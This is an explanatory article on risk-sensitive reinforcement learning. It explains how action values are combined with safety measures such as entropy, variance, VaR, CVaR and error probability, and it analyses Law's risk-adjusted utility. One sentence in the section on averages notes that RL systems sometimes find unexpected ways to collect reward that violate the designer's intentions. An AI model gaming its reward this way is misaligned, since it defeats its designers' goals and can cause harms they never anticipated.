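# Risk-adjusted utility in reinforcement learning: combining action value with a safety measure

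## What it means to weigh an action's value against its safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. The agent usually aims to collect as much reward as possible on average. But for a robot working near a staircase, two actions can have similar average rewards even though only one carries a real chance of wrecking the robot. A risk-adjusted utility combines the ordinary estimate of an action's reward with a measure of its danger into a single score, which the agent uses to choose between actions.

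### States, actions and returns

The program that learns is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step, the agent observes a state s (its position, say), takes an action a, and receives a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The standard model of this exchange is the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state and reward depends only on the current state and action. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of taking each available action in every state.

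*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, illustrates the model with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery may leave the robot stranded until someone rescues it, which gives a reward of −3. The designer chooses this penalty to represent how bad a failure is. The model doesn't forbid failure, so if searching finds enough cans, the best policy is to search even on a low battery and occasionally need a rescue.

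The quantity that the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of rewards from some moment on. Later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10. Many tasks break into episodes that end in a goal or a failure, and in these tasks γ can be 1. An error state is a state that the agent must not enter and that ends the episode, typically a crash.

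The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. "Expected" means averaged over everything that chance might do, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The action values of an optimal policy satisfy an equation that ties each value to the ones that come next:

Q*(s,a) = E[r + γ max_b Q*(s′,b)]

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over chance, and the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. An agent that had these values could behave optimally by taking the highest-valued action in every state. It would not need to predict anything, because each value already accounts for future rewards. This convenience is why people who want a cautious agent so often start from Q and combine it with a safety measure.

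### Learning the values from experience

In most problems, the agent does not know the probabilities, so it starts with arbitrary guesses for Q and corrects them after each step. It forms a slightly better-informed estimate of the last action's value by adding the reward it just received to the discounted value of what comes next. The temporal-difference error is the difference between this new estimate and the old one. The agent moves the old estimate toward the new one by a fraction α of this error, where α is the step size.

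Two algorithms do this in almost the same way. Sarsa uses the update

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

and Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, uses

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)].

In Sarsa (short for state, action, reward, state, action), a′ is the action the agent takes next. Sarsa is called on-policy because it estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploratory actions and mistakes. Q-learning updates with the next action that has the highest estimated value, whether or not the agent takes it. It is called off-policy because its estimates approach the values of the optimal policy even while the agent behaves differently.

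When the problem is small enough for a table with one entry per state and action, Q-learning converges to the optimal values with probability 1, provided the agent keeps updating every entry and the step sizes shrink suitably. Sarsa does too if the agent's policy also becomes greedy in the limit, so that it eventually stops experimenting. Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describes Q-learning as essentially optimistic and Sarsa as more pessimistic. That is a fair description of how they behave during learning, though it can make Sarsa seem more cautious than it is.

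### Choosing actions while still learning

An agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate is greedy. This works badly early on because a few unlucky samples can make the agent stop choosing the best action for good. Sutton and Barto generated 2,000 random problems, each with ten actions that gave noisy rewards, and ran several methods for 1,000 steps on each. The greedy method found the best action in only about a third of the problems. Its average reward was about 1 per step, compared with a best possible average of about 1.55.

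So the agent has to explore, sometimes taking an action that does not look best. The simplest scheme is ε-greedy choice. With a small probability ε, the agent picks uniformly at random from all the actions; otherwise, it takes the one that looks best. On the same test problems, ε = 0.1 usually led to the best action sooner than ε = 0.01, but an agent with ε = 0.1 can never take the best of ten actions more than 91 percent of the time, however much it has learned. In the remaining 9 percent, it takes actions it may already have good reason to avoid.

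Boltzmann choice, also known as softmax, grades the exploration by value:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in value affect the agent's choices. Take two actions whose values differ by 1. At τ = 1, the agent takes the better one about 2.7 times as often as the other. At τ = 10 the ratio is only 1.1, so the choice is nearly random, and at τ = 0.1 it is about 22,000, so the agent is effectively greedy. Practitioners often start with a high temperature and lower it as learning proceeds. The temperature has to suit the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the choices as halving τ.

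When ε-greedy choice picks a random action, a step off a cliff is as likely as a harmless step sideways. Boltzmann choice makes the step off the cliff less likely, but only once its estimated value has dropped, which usually happens because the agent has already fallen. Law similarly objects that the Boltzmann rule relies on the estimates as though they were accurate, when early in learning they rest on very few samples.

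### How a good average can include disasters

Suppose a robot must carry something across a site by one of three routes. The short route is quick but runs beside a drop. The middle route takes longer but passes the drop only briefly. The long route avoids the drop. A fall is an error state with a return of −10.

| Route | Return without a fall | Chance of a fall (return −10) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
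| Short | 10 | 0.05 | 9 |
| Middle | 8.5 | 0.01 | 8.315 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The expected return of Short is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9. For Middle it is 0.99 × 8.5 + 0.01 × (−10) = 8.315, and Long always returns 4. An agent that ranks the routes by expected return takes Short.

Switching between Sarsa and Q-learning would not help. They differ in how they value the next action, and there is no next action if the choice of route is the only decision in the episode. Both then move Q a fraction of the way towards the return the robot just received, and with suitably shrinking step sizes both converge to 9, 8.315 and 4. A robot that acts greedily on these values takes Short every time and falls on about one trip in twenty.

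Short may be the right choice here. If −10 accurately reflects how bad a fall is, and the robot will make thousands of trips, then Short earns the most reward even after counting the falls. Caution is justified only if a fall does harm that later good trips can't make up for, or if there will be no later trips because there is only one robot. A designer can make the penalty larger, and sometimes that is enough. But the penalty then has to account for everything that makes a fall bad, and the agent still ranks the routes by an average.

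*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example by Heger (1994) in which the average hides a large risk. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and another has 310 + 2γ, so an agent that maximizes expected return prefers the first. But the worst possible return is 44 + 2γ under the first policy and 310 + 2γ under the second. For an average gain of 1, the agent accepts a worst case that is 266 lower. Law gives a milder example with two actions. One pays 300 with probability 0.2 and 50 otherwise, while the other pays 210 or 190 with probability 0.2 each and about 33 the rest of the time. Both average 100, so ranking by expected value treats them as equal, although hardly anyone facing the choice would consider them the same gamble.

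The rewards may also fail to describe the harm at all. Sutton and Barto remark that anyone who has worked with reinforcement learning has probably seen a system find an unexpected way to collect a lot of reward, and sometimes that way violates considerations that never occurred to the designer. A risk measure helps only if it captures the harm that the rewards leave out.

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent has finished learning. An agent that is still learning can also cause disasters because it doesn't yet know what is dangerous. Law, like García and Fernández, describes ordinary exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions". An agent that explores at random has to visit a bad state before it can learn that the state is bad. In García and Fernández's example of a helicopter learning to hover, ε-greedy exploration may lead to constant crashes, especially if the random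 actions are frequent. Sutton and Barto recommend training in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, but they also point out that some environments are too hard to simulate faithfully, especially those whose behaviour depends on people.

The cliff-walking experiment in Sutton and Barto shows how Q-learning and Sarsa differ. An agent crosses a grid from start to goal, and a cliff runs along the direct path. Each ordinary move gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. With ε-greedy action selection at ε = 0.1, Q-learning learned the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so the agent's random moves occasionally took it off the cliff. Sarsa learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid and collected more reward per episode while learning.

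The agent picks one of the four moves at random 10 percent of the time, so each step beside the cliff carries a 2.5 percent chance of a random move over the edge, and ten such steps carry a chance of about 22 percent. Suppose that in some cell by the edge the best move is worth −10, two others are worth −12 each, and the step over the edge is worth −113. Q-learning passes −10 back to the previous cell. Sarsa passes back the value of whatever the agent does next, which averages about −12.7. The difference of about 2.7 per cell adds up along the edge and soon exceeds the penalty for the few extra moves of a detour, so Sarsa learns to take the detour.

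But Sarsa's caution applies only to the agent's own random moves. Sutton and Barto note that if ε gradually shrank to zero, both methods would end up on the path along the edge. In the three-route example, the ground causes the falls, not exploration, so Sarsa gives the agent no reason to avoid Short.

### Three places where safety can enter

If neither algorithm makes the agent cautious enough, the designer has to add caution to the score the agent uses to pick actions, to the quantity it learns as value, or through a limit separate from both.

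Changing the score is the lightest intervention. The agent goes on learning Q as before, but when it comes to act it ranks the actions by something like

U(s,a) = Q(s,a) − λ × risk(s,a).

Here risk(s,a) is a risk measure, a rule that summarizes the uncertain consequences of an action as one number for how dangerous it is. The safety weight λ is the amount of value the agent gives up per unit of risk avoided. At λ = 0, the agent ranks actions by Q alone. The agent can choose the action with the highest U or replace Q with U in the Boltzmann formula. In a 2005 thesis at McGill University, Law used the name "risk-adjusted utility" for a score of this sort, a weighted combination of an action's long-term value and a measure of its safety. Law used the score only to set the probabilities of actions and did not change the learned values.

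The second option is to build the caution into the learning itself, for instance by altering the update so that bad surprises move the estimate further than good ones. The caution then passes back to earlier actions as ordinary value does, so an action can score badly because it leads towards danger several steps later. García and Fernández object that the altered number no longer gives an action's true long-term return, and that a conservative update can make the whole policy overly pessimistic. The objection is sound, but losing the true return may matter little to a designer who cares more about avoiding danger.

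A limit on risk works differently, because a high return cannot justify exceeding it. The designer sets the acceptable risk, and the agent looks for the highest return among the policies that stay within that limit. A score such as U gives only a safety bias, a preference that makes accidents rarer but does not guarantee a limit on how often they happen.

García and Fernández classify these methods slightly differently. Their survey groups limits and altered values together, as changes to what the agent optimizes, and places Law's method in a separate branch for work that changes only how the agent explores. They acknowledge that the branches are closely related. A risk measure designed to guide exploration could be used as a constraint instead, which would produce a different algorithm with different results.

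## Choosing a measure of risk

The score Q(s,a) − λ × risk(s,a) needs a number for the danger of each action, and researchers disagree about which number to use. Some measures describe how widely an action's returns vary or how bad the low ones get. Others ignore the return and give the chance of a crash. Here are six of them for the three routes across the site:

| Measure | Short | Middle | Long |
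|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of outcomes (bits) | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Variance of return | 19 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Worst return | −10 | −10 | 4 |
| VaR at the 10% level | 10 | 8.5 | 4 |
| CVaR at the 10% level | 0 | 6.65 | 4 |
| Chance of a fall | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |

Higher values of entropy, variance and the chance of a fall mean more danger. The other three rows are returns, so lower values are worse. To use one of them as a penalty, a designer has to reverse its sign or subtract it from the expected return. Short ranks first by VaR and expected return but last by CVaR.

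### Entropy and variance

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A certain outcome has entropy 0 and a fair coin toss has entropy 1. Law built a risk measure around this quantity, adapting one from Yang and Qiu (2005), *A measure of risk and a decision-making model based on expected utility*:

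risk(s,a) = w H(s,a) − (1 − w) E[r] / max_b |E[r_b]|

H(s,a) is the entropy of the next state, E[r] is the expected immediate reward, and the denominator is the largest absolute expected immediate reward of any action b in state s. The weight w lies between 0 and 1.

The measure needs the reward term because entropy doesn't depend on whether the outcomes are good. A robot that is certain to fall has an entropy of 0, the same as a robot on Long. But entropy does rise where footing is unreliable. In a grid where Law made some cells slippery, an agent with w = 1 learned a path that stayed far from those cells, while an agent with w = 0 passed much closer.

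Variance is the average squared distance of the return from its mean. It also doesn't distinguish returns above the mean from returns below it. If the robot fell on 95 percent of its trips along Short instead of 5 percent, the variance would still be 19 and the entropy would still be 0.29.

Entropy and variance can also disagree, as they do for Law's two lotteries, which both average 100. The first pays 300 or 50 and has an entropy of about 0.72 bits. The second pays 210, 190 or about 33 and has an entropy of 1.97 bits. Law considers the first less risky, partly because it has fewer possible outcomes, but it has the higher variance, at 10,000 compared with about 6,700.

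Variance is a poor measure of risk here because 8,000 of the first lottery's variance of 10,000 comes from the chance of winning 300, which is not a danger. Semi-variance, which counts only deviations below the mean, is 2,000 for the first lottery and about 2,670 for the second. By this measure the second lottery is riskier, which matches Law's ranking.

Entropy gives the better answer partly by accident. A third lottery that costs 100 with probability 0.2 and pays 150 otherwise also averages 100. It has the same entropy and variance as the 300-or-50 lottery, but it is the only one of the three that can lose money. Entropy also depends on how the designer divides the outcomes. Law's second lottery lists the payment of 33 twice, at probability 0.3 each time. Merging the two entries changes nothing for the player but lowers the entropy from 1.97 to 1.37 bits.

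### Worst case, VaR and CVaR

If low returns are the worry, it makes sense to measure them directly. The simplest measure is the lowest possible return. This is −10 for both Short and Middle, although the robot falls five times as often on Short. Using this measure also makes an agent extremely cautious. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) observes that a self-driving car that must never crash would stay in the garage.

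VaR at level ρ is less strict. It is the smallest return x for which the chance of getting x or less is at least ρ. On Short, the chance of getting −10 or less is only 0.05, so VaR at the 10% level is 10. The falls do not affect this figure, which would still be 10 if a fall destroyed the whole site. At the 5% level, VaR drops abruptly to −10.

Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme case. One controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At the 30% level, VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimizes VaR picks the second controller, despite its 0.2 probability of a ten billion cost.

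CVaR averages over the whole of the worst fraction:

CVaR = (1/ρ) ∫₀^ρ VaR_u du

Half of the worst tenth of trips along Short are falls and half are successes, so their average return is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0. On Middle, only a tenth of the worst tenth are falls, so the average is 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 8.5 = 6.65. The integral matters when there are only a few possible returns. Averaging every return at or below the VaR would give 9 for Short, because no trip returns more than 10 and the average would therefore include them all.

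Middle is the best route by CVaR at the 10% level, but Long is better below about 4%, and at 1% the CVaR of Middle is −10. CVaR therefore leaves the designer to choose the level, which means deciding how rare a disaster must be before the robot may risk it for speed.

The entropic risk measure, not to be confused with entropy, averages an exponential function of the return and converts the result back to the original scale. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026), it approaches the ordinary mean as its parameter β approaches 0 and the worst case as β grows without limit.

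### Coherence

In 1999, Artzner and colleagues proposed four conditions for a sensible measure of financial risk and called a measure coherent if it meets all four. Majumdar and Pavone apply the conditions to robots. They imagine an agency that makes each robot's owner leave a deposit to cover the costs the robot might cause, and they measure the robot's risk by the size of that deposit.

- Monotonicity: if one robot never costs more than another, whatever happens, its deposit is no larger.
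- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of 100 raises the deposit by 100.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other does badly.

The expected cost, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all four. The chance of entering an error state does too, if a crash counts as a cost of 1 and nothing else costs anything, because it is then an expected cost. VaR fails subadditivity, and two later surveys, *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) and *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), fault it on the same point. The entropic risk measure fails positive homogeneity and subadditivity. The mean cost plus a multiple of the variance satisfies only translation invariance. (Majumdar and Pavone list it as failing that as well, but a constant extra cost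 leaves the variance alone and raises the mean by exactly that amount.)

Majumdar and Pavone show the practical consequences of these failures by comparing two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4, so the first is better under one disturbance and equal under the others. But the first controller's mean cost plus variance is 3.75, against 3.4375 for the second, because its lower cost under that one disturbance increases the variance. A robot that minimizes this sum therefore chooses the second controller.

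Three robots taking Short, each with an independent chance of falling, show how VaR and CVaR differ on subadditivity. Each robot has a VaR of 10 at the 10% level, for a total of 30. The chance that at least one falls is about 14%, so the VaR of their combined return is only 10, which makes pooling the robots appear to increase the risk. The CVaR is 0 for each robot alone and about 8.5 for the three together, which fits the intuition that they are unlikely to fall all at once. In 2014, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

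*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also explains that every coherent measure corresponds to a set of alternative probability models, and the measure is the expected result under the worst model in the set. For CVaR at the 10% level, the set contains every model that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as the original model does. Making a fall on Short ten times as likely raises its probability to 0.5 and gives an expected return of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, which equals the CVaR. CVaR therefore gives a designer some protection if the estimated fall rate is too low.

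Pure measures of spread, such as variance, aren't coherent in this sense, because adding a constant to every return doesn't change them. Combining one with the mean sometimes gives a coherent measure. For example, if risk(s,a) is the expected return minus CVaR, then Q − λ × risk equals (1 − λ)Q + λ CVaR, which meets the four conditions (with the sign reversed to turn returns into costs) when λ is between 0 and 1.

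Majumdar and Pavone don't require subadditivity in every case. A humanoid robot may be penalized separately for leaning and for looking away from its target, but it can't do one task without the other, so it is unclear what comparing the joint risk with the separate risks would mean.

### Which measures an agent can learn to reduce

A risk measure can be sensible in theory but hard to optimize. In the most thorough recent comparison, *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested nine measures of spread. For each one, they trained agents to maximize the expected return minus λ times that measure. The agents used policy gradients, a method that adjusts the policy directly in whatever direction improves the objective.

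In their maze, every move gives a reward of −1, except that one cell on the shortest path gives a random reward averaging −1. A cautious agent should take a slightly longer path around that cell. Agents that penalized variance or semi-variance had trouble learning this because squaring the deviations made the updates erratic. Agents using any of the other seven measures learned to take the longer path, though with some measures this took longer when the random reward was far from normally distributed.

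The measures also differed in a simulated moon lander task, where landing on the right half of the ground added a large random reward with a mean of zero. With four of the measures, agents landed on the left more than 80 percent of the time. These included CVaR deviation (the gap between mean and CVaR) and Gini deviation (half the average absolute difference between two independent returns). With standard deviation, agents landed on the left less than 60 percent of the time. Across all the tests, which also included two simulated robots, CVaR deviation and Gini deviation were the most reliable. CVaR deviation also worked over a wide range of λ, which helps when there is little data for choosing λ.

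This is good evidence against using raw variance as a training penalty, but weaker evidence about safety. Luo and colleagues made each environment risky by adding noise to the reward, so a smaller spread was bound to be the right goal.

### When the return does not record the danger

In other tasks, the return reflects little or none of the harm. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give the example of a chemical plant that may explode. The return is the plant's yield, and they consider it inappropriate for the return to also include the cost of an explosion that may kill people. They define risk as the probability that the agent ever enters an error state, given its current state and policy.

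An agent can learn the probability of ending in an error state in the same way as it learns an action value. It receives a signal of 1 when an episode ends in an error state and 0 at every other time, and the expected sum of these signals is the probability of an error. The sum must be undiscounted, because with a discount factor of 0.9, a certain error 20 steps away would count as a risk of only about 0.12.

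Geibel and Wysotzki tested the idea on a six-by-six grid with two goals and a row of error states along two of the edges. Moves went astray 21 percent of the time. Reaching a goal gave a reward of 1, and an error state gave nothing but ended the episode. The worst case was the same for every policy, so it could not be used to choose between them. Variance did not help either, because a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goals as fast as possible. Without discounting, the return is either 1 or 0, so a policy that reaches a goal with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at both p = 0.95 and p = 0.05.

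Their second task was to control the outflow of a tank. The agent's reward depended only on keeping the outflow near 0.8, while the tank level had to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. A policy that always sets the outflow to 0.8 earns the best possible return every time, so its return has zero variance. But under the average inflow, the tank level then peaks at about 0.74, and ordinary variation can easily push it over the limit, a risk that no measure based only on the return can detect.

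*Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning* (Di Castro, Oren and Mannor, 2019) makes a related point with a gambler who wins or loses one dollar on each fair toss and must stop at zero. Danger here means going bankrupt within a given number of tosses, say three. A gambler who starts with one dollar goes bankrupt with probability 0.625, and the variance of the final sum is 2. A gambler who starts with four dollars cannot go bankrupt in three tosses, yet the variance is 3. The safe gambler can also lose three dollars, while the other can lose only one, so if the return is the money won or lost, the worst case, VaR and CVaR at the 10% level all rank the safe gambler as the one in more danger.

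So coherence doesn't help if the return leaves out the harm. A large penalty for bankruptcy would make CVaR account for it, but Geibel and Wysotzki object that with penalties the designer doesn't know how likely an error remains. The probability of reaching an error state measures this directly, but it ignores severity. If scraping a wall and hitting a person are both error states, they count the same. The designer also has to know which states are errors.

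### Chance and ignorance

All these calculations assume known probabilities. Suppose instead that the chance of a fall on Short is either 0 or 0.1, and both seem equally likely to the robot. The overall chance of a fall on a single trip is still 0.05, so nothing changes for that trip. But over 1,000 trips by a fleet of such robots, there will be either no falls or about 100, whereas a known chance of 0.05 would give about 50. The fleet can also learn which chance is correct by trying Short.

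*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a review of 72 papers, separates these two sources of risk. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, which remains however much the agent learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance, and experience can remove it. For example, if a robot's movements are perfectly reliable, a hole in the floor is a danger only until the robot learns where the hole is.

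Most of the measures above don't separate the two, and some mislead an agent that has little experience. If an agent estimates probabilities by counting, an action it has tried once appears to have one certain outcome. The estimated entropy is 0, even though the agent knows almost nothing about the action.

In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) treat uncertainty about the environment as a separate risk. They consider many possible versions of the environment, calculate a policy's expected return in each, and apply a risk measure to those expected returns. For Short, the expected return is 10 in one version and 8 in the other. The worst case is 8, not −10, because each expected return already averages over the falls. A designer concerned about individual falls would need a second risk measure, applied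 to the returns within each version.

Dynamic programming makes ordinary decision problems tractable by working out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. As their main result, Benyamine and colleagues prove that if the measure of risk is monotone and depends only on the probabilities of the different returns, dynamic programming works in their framework only if the measure takes the worst version, the best version or the average over versions. VaR and CVaR over versions therefore need other methods.

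### The next step or the whole future

Risk measures also differ in how many steps ahead they cover. Law's covers one step, which takes little compute and captures immediate danger. But a safe move can leave the robot on a ledge where the next slip is fatal. Law therefore also defined a two-step version, which adds the expected entropy of the following move, and used it in all the experiments. Both versions still miss danger that builds up slowly. If each step carries a 1 percent chance of a crash, the chance over 100 steps is about 63 percent.

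A measure over the whole future catches this, but it is harder to optimize and depends on the agent's later actions as well as its current one. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) explains that the VaR of a long sum of rewards doesn't break down into one-step pieces as an expected return does, so dynamic programming fails. CVaR has a similar difficulty, and a plan that is best by CVaR at the start may not look best halfway through.

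Controlling the risk of the total return may also permit brief but serious danger. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) points out that a policy can keep the risk of its whole trajectory low and still visit high-risk states. Applying the risk measure again at every step to everything that follows guards against this, but the resulting number is harder to interpret than "the average of the worst tenth of returns".

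### Matching the measure to the task

The probability of entering an error state is the natural measure of risk for a robot that must not collide with anything. A collision is a yes-or-no event, and an engineer can state and check a requirement such as "a collision on no more than one trip in a thousand". Majumdar and Pavone agree that limits on probability suit such events.

CVaR is the better choice when losses vary in size and the return reflects them accurately, as in trading or in a delivery task where some delays are much worse than others. But it needs enough data. Luo and colleagues collected 50 episodes before each update in their maze. The worst tenth of those is five episodes and the worst hundredth is less than one, so batches of this size give an agent little information about one-in-a-hundred disasters.

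VaR is suitable when the goal is to meet a target a certain percentage of the time, such as arriving on time on 95 percent of trips, and it doesn't matter how late the other trips are. Variance makes sense when deviations in both directions are unwelcome, though in experiments by Luo and colleagues, training with CVaR deviation or Gini deviation as the penalty worked better. The worst case can work for low-level control, such as keeping a machine on a planned path, where possible disturbances are small and have known limits.

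Entropy is the hardest to justify as a measure of harm, but it needs the least information. An agent can compute it from estimated transition probabilities before anyone has specified any error states. In an unfamiliar place where unpredictable areas are usually dangerous, entropy may be the best warning available.

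## Adding risk only when actions are chosen

The simplest way to use any of these measures is to leave the learning process unchanged and consider risk only when the agent picks an action. The designer can then change the safety weight, or set it to zero, without retraining the agent. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) describes several methods that adjust a robot's caution in this way while it is running.

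Two early versions are Law's thesis and a 2013 paper by Clement Gehring and Doina Precup, who had supervised the thesis. Both are now mainly of historical interest, but methods from 2025 and 2026 have the same form and some of the same weaknesses.

### Law's risk-adjusted utility

Law wanted the agent to react to immediate danger without losing track of what each action is worth in the long run. The method takes the risk measure from the previous section, in which w sets the balance between entropy and expected immediate reward, and combines it with the action value:

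U(s,a) = p(1 − risk(s,a)) + (1 − p)Q(s,a)

The number p lies between 0 and 1. At p = 0 the agent considers only value, and at p = 1 it considers only safety. With Sarsa, the procedure is as follows:

1. In the current state, compute U for every available action.
2. Draw an action from the Boltzmann formula, with U in place of Q.
3. Take the action, observe the reward and the next state, and record both.
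4. Draw the next action in the same way.
5. Update Q with the ordinary Sarsa rule.
6. Re-estimate the transition probabilities and average rewards from the records, and recompute the risk.

The Q-learning version differs only in step 5. If the designer knows the true probabilities and rewards, the agent can use those and skip the estimation. Otherwise, the agent has to learn which actions are risky before the risk term can guide its choices.

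In the two-step version of the measure, which Law used in the experiments, the entropy term is

H₂(s,a) = H(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) H(s′,a*)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and a* is the action with the highest Q in s′. Suppose a perfectly reliable step takes the robot onto a ledge, where its best next move has an entropy of 0.9 bits. The one-step entropy of stepping onto the ledge is 0, but the two-step entropy is 0.9, so the warning comes one move earlier. The calculation assumes that the agent will choose its next move by value alone, though, and a cautious agent often won't.

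To see how the utility changes behaviour, take a state with two actions whose values are 0.5 and 0.4 and whose risks are 0.6 and 0.3. The temperature is 0.05, as in Law's experiments. At p = 0, the agent takes the first action 88 percent of the time. At p = 0.6, the utilities are

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.44 for the first action, and

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58 for the second.

The agent now takes the first action only 6 percent of the time. The two actions are equally likely at p = 0.25, where the first action's advantage in value exactly offsets its extra risk.

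### The hidden change of temperature

Raising p also makes the agent's choices more random, which is easy to miss. The Boltzmann formula depends on U/τ, which can be rearranged:

U/τ = p/τ + [Q − (p/(1 − p)) risk] / (τ/(1 − p))

The term p/τ is the same for every action, so it cancels when the formula divides by the sum over actions. This leaves a Boltzmann choice on Q − λ × risk, with a safety weight of λ = p/(1 − p) and a temperature of τ/(1 − p). So p affects both the safety weight and the temperature. At p = 0.6, the safety weight is 1.5 and the temperature is 2.5 times what the designer set.

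This has an unwelcome effect on bad actions. Suppose two actions are equally risky and have values of −0.2 and 0. Risk gives the agent no reason to change its mind about them, yet it takes the worse one more and more often as p rises:

| p | Safety weight λ | Effective temperature | Chance of the riskier action (values 0.5 and 0.4) | Chance of the worse action (values −0.2 and 0, equal risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
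| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 88% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 60% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.083 | 23% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 6% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.25 | 1% | 31% |

The effect can even make an agent less safe. If the lower-value action is also riskier by 0.1, its probability rises from 1.8 percent at p = 0 to about 6 percent at p = 0.6. This happens whenever the safer action's advantage in value is larger than its advantage in safety, because raising p then shifts weight from the larger difference to the smaller one.

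Law noticed that the method made bad actions more likely and called this counter-intuitive. The cause is the factor (1 − p), which shrinks the differences in Q between actions. In the thesis, Law instead attributes the effect to the safety term, p(1 − risk), which can be positive even for risky actions and so raises the utility of good and bad actions alike. But when two actions have the same risk, this term adds the same constant to both, and constants cancel in the Boltzmann formula.

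Law suggested modeling the choice rule on prospect theory, a psychological account in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. A simpler fix is to drop p and apply the Boltzmann formula to Q − λ × risk at the original temperature. With λ = 0.8, the agent still takes the riskier action in the first example 6 percent of the time, but the chance of the worse action in the second stays at 1.8 percent.

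The repaired rule multiplies each action's ordinary Boltzmann weight by exp(−λ × risk/τ). Actions of equal risk get the same multiplier, so their relative odds don't change. *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control* (2026) proves a similar result for a planner that generates whole sequences of actions. Multiplying each plan's probability by an exponential penalty for its violations doesn't change the relative odds of violation-free plans. Making the penalty steeper never raises the probability of a violation, and that probability approaches zero as the penalty grows if the original planner sometimes produces a violation-free plan.

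### Whether the agent still learns the best policy

Law claims that "optimality can still be achieved in the limit" as long as p is below 1, and presents this as an advantage over methods that alter the learned values. Whether the claim is true depends on the learning algorithm.

With Q-learning, the claim holds for the values. The Boltzmann formula gives every action a nonzero probability, so the agent keeps trying everything it can reach, and its estimates approach the optimal values if the step size shrinks suitably, though Law kept it at 0.25. This would work even at p = 1, since an agent that chooses by safety alone still tries every action occasionally. But the agent's behaviour doesn't become optimal while it chooses by U. To get the best policy, the designer has to switch off the risk term and let the agent act greedily on Q.

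With Sarsa, the claim fails even for the values, unless the cautious policy is also optimal. Sarsa learns the values of the policy the agent follows, and that policy is cautious at any fixed p above 0. Lowering the temperature towards zero doesn't solve this, because the agent then becomes greedy with respect to Q − λ × risk instead of Q. For Sarsa to reach the optimal values, p would also have to shrink to zero.

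The difference matters when one decision leads to another. Suppose a corridor leads to the state in the first example, with no reward on the way and no discounting. The best action in that state is worth 0.5, so Q-learning passes 0.5 back to the corridor. At p = 0.6 the agent takes that action only 6 percent of the time, so Sarsa passes back about 0.41. If another route is worth 0.45 and the designer sets p to zero after training, the Sarsa agent avoids the corridor until it has relearned the value, while the Q-learning agent enters it and collects 0.5.

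Both numbers are correct. Sarsa's 0.41 is the corridor's value to an agent that will stay cautious, and a Q-learning agent that stays cautious overestimates that value. Sarsa therefore suits an agent that will stay cautious, while Q-learning is better for one that will drop its caution later. In either case, using risk only when actions are chosen protects the learned values less completely than the description suggests.

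Some newer methods deliberately account for risk in the learning update as well. In *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Abdin (2026) trains a planner that decides which satellite a spacecraft should inspect next. The planner scores each option by its mean return minus a multiple of the variance. It also uses this score to pick the next action during the learning update, so its learned values assume cautious choices from the start.

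### Law's cliff experiments

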